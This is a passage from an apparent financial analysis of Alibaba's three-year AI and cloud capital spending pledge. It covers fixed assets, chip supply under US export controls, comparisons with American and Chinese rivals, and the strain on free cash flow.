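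| Assumed start of the plan | Group capex to 30 June 2026, RMB billion | RMB190 billion as share of that capex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2024 | 250.2 | 76% |
| 1 January 2025 | 218.4 | 87% |
| 24 February 2025 | 203.6 | 93% |
| 1 April 2025 | 193.7 | 98% |

Xu's RMB120 billion for AI and cloud was about 95% of the RMB126.6 billion in group capex over his four quarters. If that share stayed the same, spending counted from October 2024 would total about RMB237 billion by June 2026, and spending counted from January 2025 about RMB207 billion. Wu is unlikely to have rounded either to RMB190 billion. Counting from 24 February gives RMB193 billion and counting from April gives RMB184 billion, both close enough given how round Xu's and Wu's figures are.

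April 2025 is the simpler start date to assume, because it avoids splitting a quarter and matches the start of Alibaba's fiscal year. The plan would then end in March 2028.

What Alibaba counts matters more. If Wu's total starts in April, it includes all but about RMB4 billion of the group's capex over fifteen months, which leaves very little for warehouses, shops and offices. If it starts in February, the remainder is about RMB14 billion, which seems more plausible for a company with a large logistics and retail business.

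Alibaba's statements suggest that it does not carefully separate AI and cloud spending from its total capex. On its August 2025 call, management said the quarter's investment in AI and cloud infrastructure was RMB38.6 billion, which was nearly all of the group's capex. A year later, Alibaba said its capex of nearly $10 billion for the June 2026 quarter reflected "AI-related investment", again without deducting anything for other purposes.

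Alibaba may be counting everything except office campuses. Over the five quarters from April 2025 to June 2026, it subtracted a total of RMB190.4 billion from operating cash to reach free cash flow, almost exactly Wu's RMB190 billion. But the same method gives RMB127.1 billion for the four quarters that Xu put at about RMB120 billion, so the match could be a coincidence. Either way, Wu's figure probably includes some spending that has little to do with AI or the cloud. That spending is likely to be small, because computing accounted for most of the increase in capex, but Alibaba has not published a figure that would confirm this.

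Management gave a third total on the August 2025 call, saying that Alibaba had invested more than RMB100 billion over the previous four quarters in AI infrastructure and in research on AI products. Research is an operating expense and not part of the pledge, so the rise from "over RMB100 billion" in August to "about RMB120 billion" in November does not measure what Alibaba spent on infrastructure in between.

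### Halfway by the end of June 2026

Wu told analysts in August 2026 that the plan was on schedule. By his figure, Alibaba had spent exactly half of the money. If the plan began in April 2025, five of its twelve quarters had passed, or 42% of the time, so Alibaba was ahead of an even pace. The whole lead came from the April to June 2026 quarter, since at the end of March Alibaba had spent 33% of the money in 33% of the time.

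Alibaba can keep its promise to exceed RMB380 billion without spending faster than its average so far. The remaining RMB190 billion, spread over the seven quarters to March 2028, comes to RMB27.1 billion a quarter. That is about what Alibaba spent in the March 2026 quarter, its lowest since the plan began. If it kept up its average for the five quarters to June 2026, it would have spent about RMB465 billion by March 2028. At the pace of the June 2026 quarter, it would pass RMB380 billion around the end of March 2027, a year early.

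## What had been built by mid-2026: data centres, servers and chips

By the end of March 2026, a year into the plan, Alibaba had put most of its new spending into computers, and nearly all of its long-lived assets were in China. Its accounts give the cost of what it owns, but not the number of processors it runs or the power its data centres draw. Outsiders have to estimate those from chip shipments, contracts and management's remarks.

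### Four-fifths of the increase was in computers

Alibaba reports the original cost of each class of its property and equipment. The figures cover the whole group and end before the June 2026 quarter, when the company spent another RMB67.7 billion.

| RMB billion | March 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer equipment and software | 157.3 | 238.8 | +81.5 |
| Buildings and other property | 104.6 | 121.4 | +16.8 |
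| Construction in progress | 54.8 | 55.6 | +0.8 |
| Furniture, vehicles and other equipment | 15.1 | 17.7 | +2.7 |
| **Total cost** | **331.8** | **433.5** | **+101.8** |
| Depreciation and impairment to date | −128.4 | −150.8 | −22.4 |
| **Book value** | **203.3** | **282.7** | **+79.4** |

Computers and software made up four-fifths of the increase in cost, and buildings most of the rest. The breakdown doesn't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, or cloud machines from those that run Taobao.

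The total rose by about RMB24 billion less than the year's capex of RMB126.1 billion, probably because Alibaba scrapped or sold old assets. The depreciation figures support this explanation. Alibaba charged RMB35.0 billion of depreciation during the year, but accumulated depreciation rose by only RMB22.4 billion, so assets carrying about RMB12.6 billion of past depreciation must have been removed from the books. If many of those assets were old servers, Alibaba bought more than RMB81.5 billion of new computers.

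Alibaba's balance of construction in progress hardly changed, but the company may have kept building. The balance stays level when Alibaba finishes premises about as fast as it starts new ones.

Depreciation is also the best evidence in the accounts that the new machines were working, since a company starts to depreciate an asset when it is ready for use. The cloud segment's depreciation and related charges rose 82% in fiscal 2026, from RMB15.9 billion to RMB28.9 billion. Some of the increase came from servers that Alibaba bought in late 2024 and early 2025, before the plan began, and depreciated for a full year for the first time in fiscal 2026.

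### Orders for equipment and contracts for space

At the end of March 2026, Alibaba had signed contracts for RMB54.1 billion of future capital spending, up from RMB45.3 billion a year earlier. Almost all of it was due within twelve months. The company also owed RMB33.7 billion for property and equipment it had already bought. The two total RMB87.8 billion, so much of the cash Alibaba paid out in the June quarter could have been for things it had ordered, or even received, by March.

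Its commitments outside capex grew much faster, from RMB84.2 billion to RMB200.1 billion. They include fees for co-location and bandwidth (network capacity), licensed copyrights and marketing. Alibaba doesn't give a figure for each. The increase of RMB115.8 billion is nearly as large as the year's capex.

Data-centre contracts are the most likely explanation for the increase. The amount due in one to five years almost tripled, from RMB46.8 billion to RMB133.6 billion, and companies rarely book advertising that far ahead. A large copyright or sponsorship deal could account for some of the increase. But if most of it is for co-location, Alibaba had arranged to use far more data-centre space than one would infer from its capital expenditure.

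The note on leases is of limited use here because Alibaba's leases are mainly for shops, offices, warehouses and land. Their annual cost fell from RMB11.1 billion to RMB7.6 billion, probably because the company had sold its Sun Art supermarkets and Intime department stores. Rented data-centre space mostly falls under the co-location commitments.

### New regions abroad, most of the assets at home

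Cloud companies usually announce their growth by region. A region is a place where customers can choose to run their software, and it contains one or more availability zones. Each zone is made up of one or more data centres and has its own power and network, so that a failure in one zone doesn't stop the others.

The following openings and plans date from the period since the pledge.

| Place | What Alibaba opened or announced | Date |
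|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia | A second Malaysian region, after Kuala Lumpur | Opened June 2026 |
| Brazil and France | New facilities | Opened in the months before September 2026 |
| Netherlands | First Dutch region, with two data centres in Amsterdam | Announced September 2026, opened 29 October |
| Türkiye and Finland | First region in each country | Announced September 2026, for the following 12 months |
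| Malaysia, Germany, United Arab Emirates, France, Hong Kong | More data centres | Announced September 2026 |

By November 2026 Alibaba had six data centres in Malaysia, three of them in Johor. The Business Times' *Alibaba to add data centres in Europe, Middle East amid AI push* reports the Brazilian and French openings, and a press release by Alibaba Cloud (2026), the company's cloud business, describes the September plans. These announcements give the number of sites but not their capacity in megawatts, so it is hard to tell a large campus from a few rented halls.

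Even the number of regions is uncertain. Alibaba's annual report gives 34 at the end of March 2026, while the later September release gives 31, with 107 availability zones. Alibaba either closed some regions or counted them differently in the two documents.

Alibaba's regions in Türkiye and Finland were probably still plans in October, although ITPro's *Alibaba Cloud's European push continues with first public cloud region* reported that month that they had recently launched, along with the one in Amsterdam. The article gave a new total of 32 regions and 109 zones, which is one region and two zones more than in September. The Amsterdam opening alone explains that increase.

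The foreign regions matter more for winning customers than for their share of the RMB380 billion. Substantially all of Alibaba's long-lived assets were in China in March 2026, according to its annual report, so either the company rents most of its space abroad or its foreign sites are small compared with the Chinese ones. The foreign sites also carry their own risks. According to the report, conflicts in the Middle East had disrupted data centres, among other things, in areas where Alibaba operates.

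Information about individual sites inside China is scarcer. TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud Plans to More Than Double Global Modular Data Center Capacity* (2026) describes a plan for the current year. A modular data centre is assembled on site from factory-built sections, which shortens construction. The plan suggests that Alibaba wanted space quickly, though the size of the expansion is hard to judge without the starting figure.

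Some large installations of Alibaba's technology belong to other companies. In November 2026 a cluster of 10,000 Zhenwu chips started up in the Greater Bay Area, the region around Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macau. The state-owned operator China Telecom owns and runs the cluster, so it is not part of Alibaba's own building programme. There are plans to expand it to 100,000 chips.

### How many gigawatts?

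Alibaba's accounts don't give its data-centre capacity in gigawatts, so the best available figure is a rough upper limit, the total for all data centres in China. The Daily Upside's *Can Alibaba Become a Serious Hyperscaler?* cites a McKinsey report that put that total at about 20 GW at the end of 2025, out of about 82 GW worldwide. It also cites a Bloomberg figure of about 12 GW for Microsoft.

The Chinese total includes telecoms operators, rival cloud companies and all other data-centre owners, so Alibaba's share must be far below 20 GW. Microsoft has also outspent Alibaba by a wide margin, so Alibaba probably had less than 10 GW in mid-2026, and possibly much less. The 20 GW figure often associated with Alibaba is its target for 2032.

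### Which processors the money could buy

Most Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's chips for training models, but US export controls prevented companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced ones. Nvidia sold them a weaker chip, the H20, made only for the Chinese market. In April 2025, two months after Alibaba's pledge, the Trump administration restricted the H20 too, according to Finance.ua's *Китайські технологічні гіганти переносять навчання ШІ-моделей за кордон через санкції США*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report from November 2025. The US later allowed H20 sales again, but Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

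By September 2026, Chinese companies could get a stronger Nvidia processor, the H200, only in specific cases, according to The Daily Upside. Nvidia had released two newer generations since the H200. A Chinese cloud company with plenty of money could therefore still be unable to plan its chip purchases more than a few months ahead.

Alibaba says in its annual report that export controls "have affected" its ability to acquire components and computing capacity, and warns that they may do so again.

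Chinese chips were the main alternative, and Huawei was their leading supplier. Finance.ua reported that Chinese technology companies were increasingly using domestic chips for inference but still preferred Nvidia for training. Inference is easier to move to new chips because a company can spread it over smaller groups of machines and replace them gradually. Alibaba's cloud software can manage clusters that mix chips from different designers, but the company's accounts don't show how many of each designer's chips it had.

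T-Head gave Alibaba a second source of chips that no US licensing decision about Nvidia could cut off directly, though it still relied on outside factories to make them. In May 2026 Eddie Wu told analysts that T-Head had reached mass production and that Alibaba had "secured autonomy over our compute supply chain", in the wording that Alibaba Cloud published. The claim of autonomy was too strong, since six months later management was still describing a gradual reduction in Alibaba's dependence on foreign computing as T-Head's output grew.

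### Why 560,000 chips shipped is not 560,000 in service

Alibaba (2026) announced that T-Head had shipped more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips by 20 May 2026, up from a reported 470,000 in March. Alibaba had said in its March-quarter results, a week before that announcement, that it had deployed more than 100,000 of the chips on its public cloud.

The smaller number is under a fifth of the larger one, and the gap has several possible causes:

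- **Sales to others.** More than 400 outside customers had deployed Zhenwu chips by May. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Expands AI Push With Model Update, New Chip* (2026) names China Telecom, the carmaker FAW and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank. A chip in a customer's own data centre adds nothing to Alibaba's capacity.
- **Internal use.** Alibaba needs processors to train Qwen and to run AI features in its own apps, and it may keep those outside the public cloud.
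- **Time.** After a chip leaves the factory, someone has to mount it in a server, connect it to a network and a power supply, and test it.
- **Age.** The total is cumulative and covers more than one generation. It may include chips that T-Head shipped before the pledge, or that their owners have since retired.

Alibaba also said in May that more than 60% of T-Head's computing capacity served external customers. If that share applied to the number of chips, about 336,000 of the 560,000 would have served those customers. Only about 100,000 were on the public cloud, which would leave some 236,000 in customers' own data centres or in systems that Alibaba ran for particular clients.

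This calculation is rough. Newer chips do more work than older ones, so 60% of capacity is not 60% of chips, and "more than 100,000" could mean a much higher number. Still, it suggests that a large part of T-Head's output never became part of the infrastructure that the RMB380 billion was meant to fund. When T-Head sells a processor to China Telecom, Alibaba records revenue and China Telecom records the capital expenditure.

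The Zhenwu total overstates how many Zhenwu chips Alibaba was running. It also leaves out all the Nvidia processors and other Chinese chips in Alibaba's servers, so taken alone it could understate the company's total computing power.

### Renting Nvidia chips in South-East Asia

Alibaba could use Nvidia's best processors by renting them abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were among the Chinese companies training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, according to Finance.ua. The practice grew steadily after the H20 restrictions of April 2025.

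In a typical arrangement, a company from outside China buys the chips and runs the data centre, often in Singapore or Malaysia. The Chinese customer signs a lease, sends its training data and software over the network, and can copy the finished model back to China. The chips never enter China or belong to a Chinese company.

Opening its own data centre in Malaysia would not have given Alibaba the same access. A US rule of October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were for an entity headquartered in China, according to National Law Review, an American legal publication. The rule covered Chinese companies' foreign data centres, but did not expressly address computing time that someone else sold to a Chinese customer. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" would have tightened control over such rentals, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025.

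Chinese companies and their landlords took the remaining gap in the rules to mean that the arrangement was allowed. One Singapore data-centre operator told the Financial Times that it was the obvious choice and complied with the law. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. A US rule of November 2026 has since targeted the practice.

Renting abroad had limits even while it lasted, because Chinese law stops companies from taking personal data out of the country. Alibaba could train a general model abroad but had to use computers in China to adapt one to a local client's private records.

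Like co-location fees, payments for rented processors are normally a running cost, so they may not appear in capex. The company may list a long contract among its commitments, and accounting rules can require it to record an asset if it controls particular machines for a fixed period, but the cash it pays is still rent. So if Alibaba trained a Qwen model on rented Nvidia chips, the cost probably falls outside the RMB190 billion it says it has invested.

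The pledge therefore leaves out some of the computing power Alibaba could use, and no public figure shows how much it rented.

### Customers still waiting in May 2026

Wu said in November 2025 that orders were growing faster than Alibaba could install servers. According to VectorShift's transcript of the May 2026 call, he said through an interpreter that many customers were still waiting for access to Alibaba's AI model service because supply could not keep up, and that "there isn't a single card [processor board] on our servers that is idle".

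The remark about idle cards is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers only processors already in servers, and some of those may be busy with work that no customer pays for. Alibaba trains its own models on such machines, and its consumer Qwen service, which passed 295 million monthly users in March 2026, also needs computing power.

Wu said Alibaba had raised its price per token and that customers had accepted the increase. This suggests that capacity was scarce, because a seller with spare capacity would find it difficult to raise prices, especially when many of the models on offer are free to download and run elsewhere. Scarcity does not explain all of the increase, since customers were also paying more because agents use models for harder tasks.

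Alibaba was also paying higher prices. According to VectorShift's summary of the same call, a new server cost more than twice as much as a year earlier. If that applied to everything Alibaba bought in the June 2026 quarter, the equipment it bought for RMB67.7 billion would have cost less than RMB34 billion a year earlier. Alibaba spent RMB38.7 billion in the June 2025 quarter, so it could have spent 75% more and received less equipment.

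That is the extreme case, since buildings did not necessarily double in price and a more expensive server may also be more powerful. But it shows why a record quarter of capital spending may not have shortened the queue. Spending more can't quickly fix a shortage if every other cloud company is bidding for the same components, and in China export controls reduce the supply further.

In November 2026, Alibaba's management forecast that worldwide demand for computing would exceed supply for several years, and that the shortage would be especially severe in China for the next two or so, according to AlphaSense's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings*. Alibaba has an interest in that forecast, because it sells computing and wants investors to accept the cost of building more. If the forecast is right, customers should start using new servers as soon as Alibaba can install them, and the number it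 can get will limit the programme.

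## How the plan compares with US and Chinese rivals

The RMB380 billion that Alibaba pledged in February 2025 was a large sum for a Chinese company, but US rivals planned to spend much more. The pledge averaged about $18 billion a year over three years. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its fiscal year to June 2025, and Meta planned up to $65 billion of capital spending in calendar 2025. Alibaba's yearly average was a little over a fifth of Microsoft's figure and a little over a quarter of Meta's.

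*Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit in November 2025, reported that the plan set Alibaba apart from much of its domestic competition. But by the autumn of 2026, according to press reports, Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, was spending more than Alibaba, and ByteDance was spending at least as much.

### Amazon plans four times the pledge in one year

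The four biggest American spenders all had higher spending plans for 2026 in October than in January. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects their forecasts. The last column adds what each company spent in the third quarter.

| $ billion | 2026 plan, in January | 2026 plan, in October | Capex, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
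| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Alibaba (pledge's yearly average) | about 18 | about 18 | 7.5 |

Alibaba's entire three-year pledge is worth about a quarter of what Amazon planned to spend in 2026 alone. Averaged over three years, the pledge is about a twelfth of Amazon's plan per year. At its third-quarter pace, Amazon would spend the full RMB380 billion in about nine weeks.

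Alibaba spent RMB145.0 billion (about $21.4 billion) on capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026, including RMB50.5 billion in the September quarter. Over the same nine months, Alphabet spent $132.0 billion and Meta $85.8 billion. If Alibaba spends as much in the December quarter as it did in the September quarter, its total for the year will be about $29 billion, or 13% of Amazon's plan, 17% of Microsoft's and about a fifth of Meta's.

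Alibaba's capex has hardly changed as a share of the four American companies' combined capex. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a Financial Times report, puts the four companies' capex at $207 billion for the quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Alibaba's rose from about $4.4 billion to $7.5 billion over the same period, moving from 3.9% of the American total to 3.6%. Its share was about 4% over the first nine months of 2026, which include a June quarter when its spending was unusually high. In dollars, however, the gap grew from about $109 billion a quarter to about $200 billion.

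A stronger yuan also helped Alibaba keep pace. Its September-quarter capex rose 60% in yuan but about 70% in dollars.

The American companies expect to increase spending again in 2027. Amazon forecast "meaningfully more" and Alphabet a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks the four could together spend a trillion dollars. Eddie Wu likewise told analysts that Alibaba's heaviest investment would come in 2027 and the first half of 2028 (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*).

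### Half of Amazon's effort by revenue, nearly double by cash

Comparing capex with revenue accounts for the companies' different sizes. In the September 2026 quarter, Alibaba spent 19% of its revenue on capex, about half of Amazon's share of roughly 38%. Alibaba's share had risen quickly, from 9% in fiscal 2025 and 12% in fiscal 2026.

Amazon and Alibaba both sell many goods that have little to do with the cloud, so their capex is better compared with cloud revenue than with total revenue. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud arm, had capex of $51.1 billion in the quarter on revenue of $46 billion, or 111%. Alibaba's total capex was 83% of its cloud revenue in the September quarter and 140% in the June quarter, averaging 108% across the two. These figures are rough, because some of Alibaba's capex goes on warehouses and offices and its cloud revenue includes sales to its own companies,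 but they suggest that Alibaba was investing about as heavily as Amazon for the size of its cloud business.

Relative to its operating cash flow, Alibaba was spending far more than any of the four American companies. The next table covers July to September 2026. The American companies' operating cash flow is estimated by adding the capex and free cash flow in Finance.ua's summary, while Alibaba's comes from its own results.

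| $ billion | Capex | Free cash flow | Operating cash flow | Capex as share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 7.5 | −5.1 | 2.3 | 322% |
| Amazon | 75.8 | −33.5 | 42.3 | 179% |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 42.3 | 122% |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | 32.8 | 106% |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 18.6 | 63.8 | 71% |

Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* gives a much smaller cash outflow for Amazon, $7.6 billion, probably because that figure is a twelve-month total that includes earlier, better quarters.

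Alibaba's ratio of capex to operating cash flow was 306% for the six months to September, so the September quarter was not an outlier. The ratio is high largely because operating cash flow fell from RMB163.5 billion in fiscal 2025 to RMB76.2 billion in fiscal 2026, when Alibaba spent heavily on one-hour delivery and on winning users for its Qwen app. If operating cash flow had stayed at its fiscal 2025 average of about RMB41 billion a quarter, September-quarter capex would have been 123% of it, about the same as Alphabet's share. Spending on shopping and consumer apps therefore strains Alibaba's cash as much as spending on data centres does.

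Alibaba (2026) reported that customers were paying more in advance for cloud services, which raised operating cash flow for the quarter. Without those payments, the ratio would have been even higher.

### Tencent and ByteDance overtake

Tencent's capex was about $1.8 billion in the September 2025 quarter, less than half of Alibaba's. A year later it had risen to RMB81.4 billion, or about $12 billion. Eastmoney's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026) put the increase at 527%.

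ByteDance is private and doesn't publish accounts, so its figures come from press reports based on unnamed sources. The next table shows which figures come from press reports and which from company accounts. Tencent's figures cover the second and third quarters of each year, and all but the latest quarter's are calculated from reported growth rates.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
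| Alibaba, April to September | RMB70.2 billion | RMB118.2 billion | Reported |
| Tencent, April to September | about RMB32 billion | about RMB134 billion | Reported, partly calculated |
| Alibaba, full year | RMB123.8 billion | about RMB195 billion, if the December quarter matches September's | Reported; 2026 is an estimate |
| ByteDance, full year | about RMB150 billion | from RMB160 billion to about RMB470 billion | Press reports |

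The range for ByteDance is wide because the reported figures kept rising. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported a plan of RMB160 billion for 2026, more than half of it for advanced chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reported in early May that the company had raised the plan to more than RMB200 billion. Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) gave a figure more than twice as high.

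The $70 billion is only an upper limit that ByteDance was discussing, and Bloomberg still described the company as "considering" it in September, in The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026* (2026). Bloomberg also called it more than double the 2025 total, although it is more than triple the roughly $21 billion that the Financial Times reported for 2025. Perhaps one 2025 figure covers AI infrastructure and the other all capex. The loan in the headline, worth US$29.6 billion, makes a large increase easier to believe, though ByteDance raised it mainly for general corporate purposes.

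ByteDance would spend more in one year than Alibaba pledged for three if it spends $70 billion, or about the same as Alibaba in 2026 if it spends RMB200 billion. Either way, Alibaba no longer has the clear lead among Chinese companies that its pledge seemed to give it.

The evidence is firmer for Tencent, whose capex leaves out part of what it spent. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) gives its free cash flow for the quarter as minus RMB69.1 billion, or plus RMB16.9 billion without prepayments for computing. Tencent therefore paid RMB86 billion in advance for computing, which is more than its capex for the quarter. Its third-quarter capex and prepayments came to RMB167 billion, more than Alibaba's capex of RMB145.0 billion for January to September.

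Tencent's management told analysts that capital spending was at its peak and would stay near that level through 2027 before easing in 2028, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*. At RMB81.4 billion a quarter, Tencent would spend about RMB326 billion in a year, or 86% of what Alibaba pledged over three years.

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, and the state telecom operators also build AI data centres. The operators' total capital spending is hard to compare with Alibaba's because it also covers mobile networks and cables.

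### What a dollar of capex buys

Capex is a poor measure of how much computing a company gets. Data centres can be cheaper to build and run in China than in America, so the gap between Alibaba and its American rivals might be considerably smaller in computing capacity than in spending.

Lower building costs in China can't narrow the spending gap with US rivals by much. *TikTok'un sahibi ByteDance'tan Çin'de dev yatırım*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim on ByteDance's planned cluster in Inner Mongolia, puts the up-front cost of an AI data centre in China at about RMB160 billion per gigawatt. It also describes a 600-megawatt project by the social network RedNote, budgeted at about RMB15 billion before chips, or RMB25 billion per gigawatt. If the two estimates are comparable, chips account for more than four-fifths of the cost. An American company that paid the same for chips but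 twice as much for everything else would pay only 16% more in total.

Buildings may account for a larger share of spending in America than this suggests. Alphabet said that 35% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to data centres and 65% to servers and networking. Its buildings could be more expensive, or it could be building data centres well before it fills them.

If Alibaba spent its entire RMB380 billion pledge on new AI data centres, at RMB160 billion per gigawatt, it would get about 2.4 gigawatts of capacity.

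Cheap electricity is an advantage that doesn't show up in capex, because power is a running cost. Ulanqab, where ByteDance plans its cluster and Alibaba also has computing facilities, offers fairly cheap renewable power and a cool climate that lowers cooling costs. But water is scarce there, and the city government wants tighter control of how much new projects use.

Chips matter most, and US companies probably have the advantage because export controls keep Nvidia's newest processors from Chinese buyers. Domestic chips may be cheaper to buy but still cost more for the same amount of computing. For example, if a Chinese chip cost half as much as an Nvidia chip but did a third of the work, each unit of computing would cost 50% more, before counting the extra space and electricity.

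Companies also can't always get the chips they want, even when they have the money. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance planned to move part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers after the US tightened its rules, according to a December 2026 Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times (*Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*). China's chip factories were already struggling to meet demand.

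Limited access to advanced computing affects some work more than other work. Tencent told analysts that its next model would take longer to train because less advanced computing was available. It expected no effect on cloud revenue because its cloud services could run on domestic chips. Alibaba's position is probably similar. "Domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected," Wu said in November, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026).

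Rising prices also distort comparisons over time. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* attributes ByteDance's budget increase in May partly to more expensive memory chips. American companies buy from many of the same memory makers, so higher prices presumably account for part of their budget growth too.

Data-centre capacity can also be compared by electrical power, which doesn't depend on prices. ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that China's data centres have more than 24 gigawatts of capacity, with another 20 gigawatts on the way. The current capacity is at least twice Microsoft's, and on McKinsey's slightly lower count China had about a quarter of the world's total. But these totals include both ordinary and AI data centres, and less efficient chips do less computing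 with the same electricity, so China's share of the world's AI computing is probably smaller than its share of the power.

### Rented capacity and future contracts

Even the dollar totals vary by source. Amazon's third-quarter capex is $75.8 billion in one report, $77.3 billion in another and $78.7 billion in Fitzgerald's count, which includes finance leases. The $2.9 billion gap between the highest and lowest figures equals nearly 40% of Alibaba's capex for the quarter.

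Capex also leaves out ordinary rent, which is a larger problem for the comparison. SemiAnalysis estimates that ByteDance uses about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, nearly 5 gigawatts, and leases most of it. Alibaba also rents space at home and Nvidia processors abroad. In America, Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Meta has agreed to fund only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease from 2028 and 2029.

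The companies' future commitments suggest how much spending their capex figures leave out. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. At the end of March 2026, Alibaba's commitments, for capital spending and everything else, totaled RMB254.2 billion (about $37 billion). Alphabet's total is about 29 times as large, while its planned capex for 2026 is about seven times Alibaba's likely figure.

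The two totals aren't fully comparable. Alphabet's includes energy and inventory for computer systems it sells to others, while Alibaba's includes marketing and film rights. Alphabet's contracts may also run for many more years. But the difference between the totals is so large that adding rented and promised capacity would almost certainly widen the gap between the two companies.

### Can Alibaba get by on less?

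One reading of these figures is that American companies have outspent Alibaba by too much for it to catch up. Alibaba would need to get more than seven times as much computing from each dollar to match Amazon's purchases in 2026, and almost five times as much to match Meta's. Cheaper buildings and T-Head's in-house chips might save money, but not on that scale, and the limits on chips make the gap harder to close. Other American companies are also starting to spend heavily. SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, planned to invest $88.1 billion that year, about three times Alibaba's likely capex.

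Alibaba may instead be getting more for its money. Its cloud revenue grew 53% in the September quarter, while AWS's grew 39%. By a rough measure, Alibaba's quarterly cloud revenue rose from a year earlier by about RMB18 for every RMB100 of capex over the latest two quarters, while AWS's rose by about $14 for every $100.

This modest lead may not come from efficiency. Alibaba rents some of its capacity, and the test leaves out the rent it pays. It also raised some of its prices during the year, and its cloud revenue includes sales of computing equipment, which don't require it to build a data centre. A server bought in September had hardly begun to earn anything. Still, the test counts against the idea that Alibaba's smaller budget has held back its sales so far.

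Investors haven't clearly favored either side. The four American companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their third-quarter results, which suggests many shareholders thought they were spending too much. But Alibaba's shares had also fallen about 40% in 2026 because investors worried about Chinese consumers and the company's AI spending, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*.

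The first reading is more convincing for computing power, and so for the race to train the most capable models, which depends heavily on it. It is less convincing for the cloud business, because Alibaba makes most of its sales in China and doesn't need as many processors as Amazon to serve customers there.

Alibaba's main rivals in China are Tencent and ByteDance. They face the same export controls and buy from many of the same chip suppliers, so their budgets are easier to compare with Alibaba's than those of US companies. Tencent's heavier spending has not yet led to faster growth. Its cloud revenue grew more slowly than Alibaba's in the September quarter (35% against 53%), partly because it needs much of its computing capacity for its own models and its AI agent, WorkBuddy. But most of that spending is only a few months old, and Tencent has said it is giving more of its capacity to cloud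 customers.

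## Paying for the plan and testing whether it earns its cost

When Alibaba made its pledge, its businesses still brought in more cash than it invested. Free cash flow was an inflow of RMB73.9 billion in fiscal 2025. It became an outflow of RMB46.6 billion in fiscal 2026, followed by RMB79.1 billion in the six months to September 2026, according to Alibaba (2026).

The middle row of the table is the difference between the other two. It is mostly capex, excluding spending on office campuses. Some columns are off by RMB0.1 billion because of rounding.

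| RMB billion | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | April to September 2025 | April to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 163.5 | 76.2 | 30.8 | 38.6 |
| Capex and adjustments | −89.6 | −122.8 | −71.4 | −117.8 |
| **Free cash flow** | **73.9** | **−46.6** | **−40.7** | **−79.1** |

### Delivery subsidies first, then data centres

Alibaba's free cash flow fell by RMB120.5 billion between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. Higher capex and adjustments accounted for only RMB33.2 billion of the drop, or 28%. The other RMB87.3 billion came from a fall in operating cash flow, to less than half the previous year's level.

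Alibaba attributed the year's fall in cash flow mainly to one-hour delivery and cloud infrastructure, but didn't say how much each contributed. Inside Retail's *Why is Alibaba making more profit from its shopping business?* (2026) reports that Alibaba committed RMB50 billion to its delivery push, in which it is using subsidies to compete with Meituan and JD.com. If Alibaba spent all of that in fiscal 2026, it would account for about 57% of the fall in operating cash flow and 41% of the fall in free cash flow.

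The real cost of the delivery war may well have been higher. Alibaba's e-commerce profit (adjusted EBITA) was RMB11.3 billion in the September 2025 quarter and RMB38.9 billion a year later. Smaller delivery losses accounted for most of that RMB27.5 billion increase, so the delivery war cost Alibaba most of that amount in a single quarter.

Alibaba also spent operating cash on promoting its Qwen app, which is part of the cost of its AI strategy but not of its infrastructure. In the March 2026 quarter, profit from Chinese e-commerce fell by RMB15.7 billion from a year earlier, and losses in the segment that then included the app widened by RMB17.7 billion. Alibaba named the cost of winning Qwen users as one reason for that quarter's cash outflow.

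From April 2026, infrastructure instead accounted for the whole decline in free cash flow. Cash from operations in the six months to September was RMB7.9 billion higher than a year earlier, because delivery losses shrank and cloud customers paid more in advance, but capex and adjustments rose by RMB46.4 billion.

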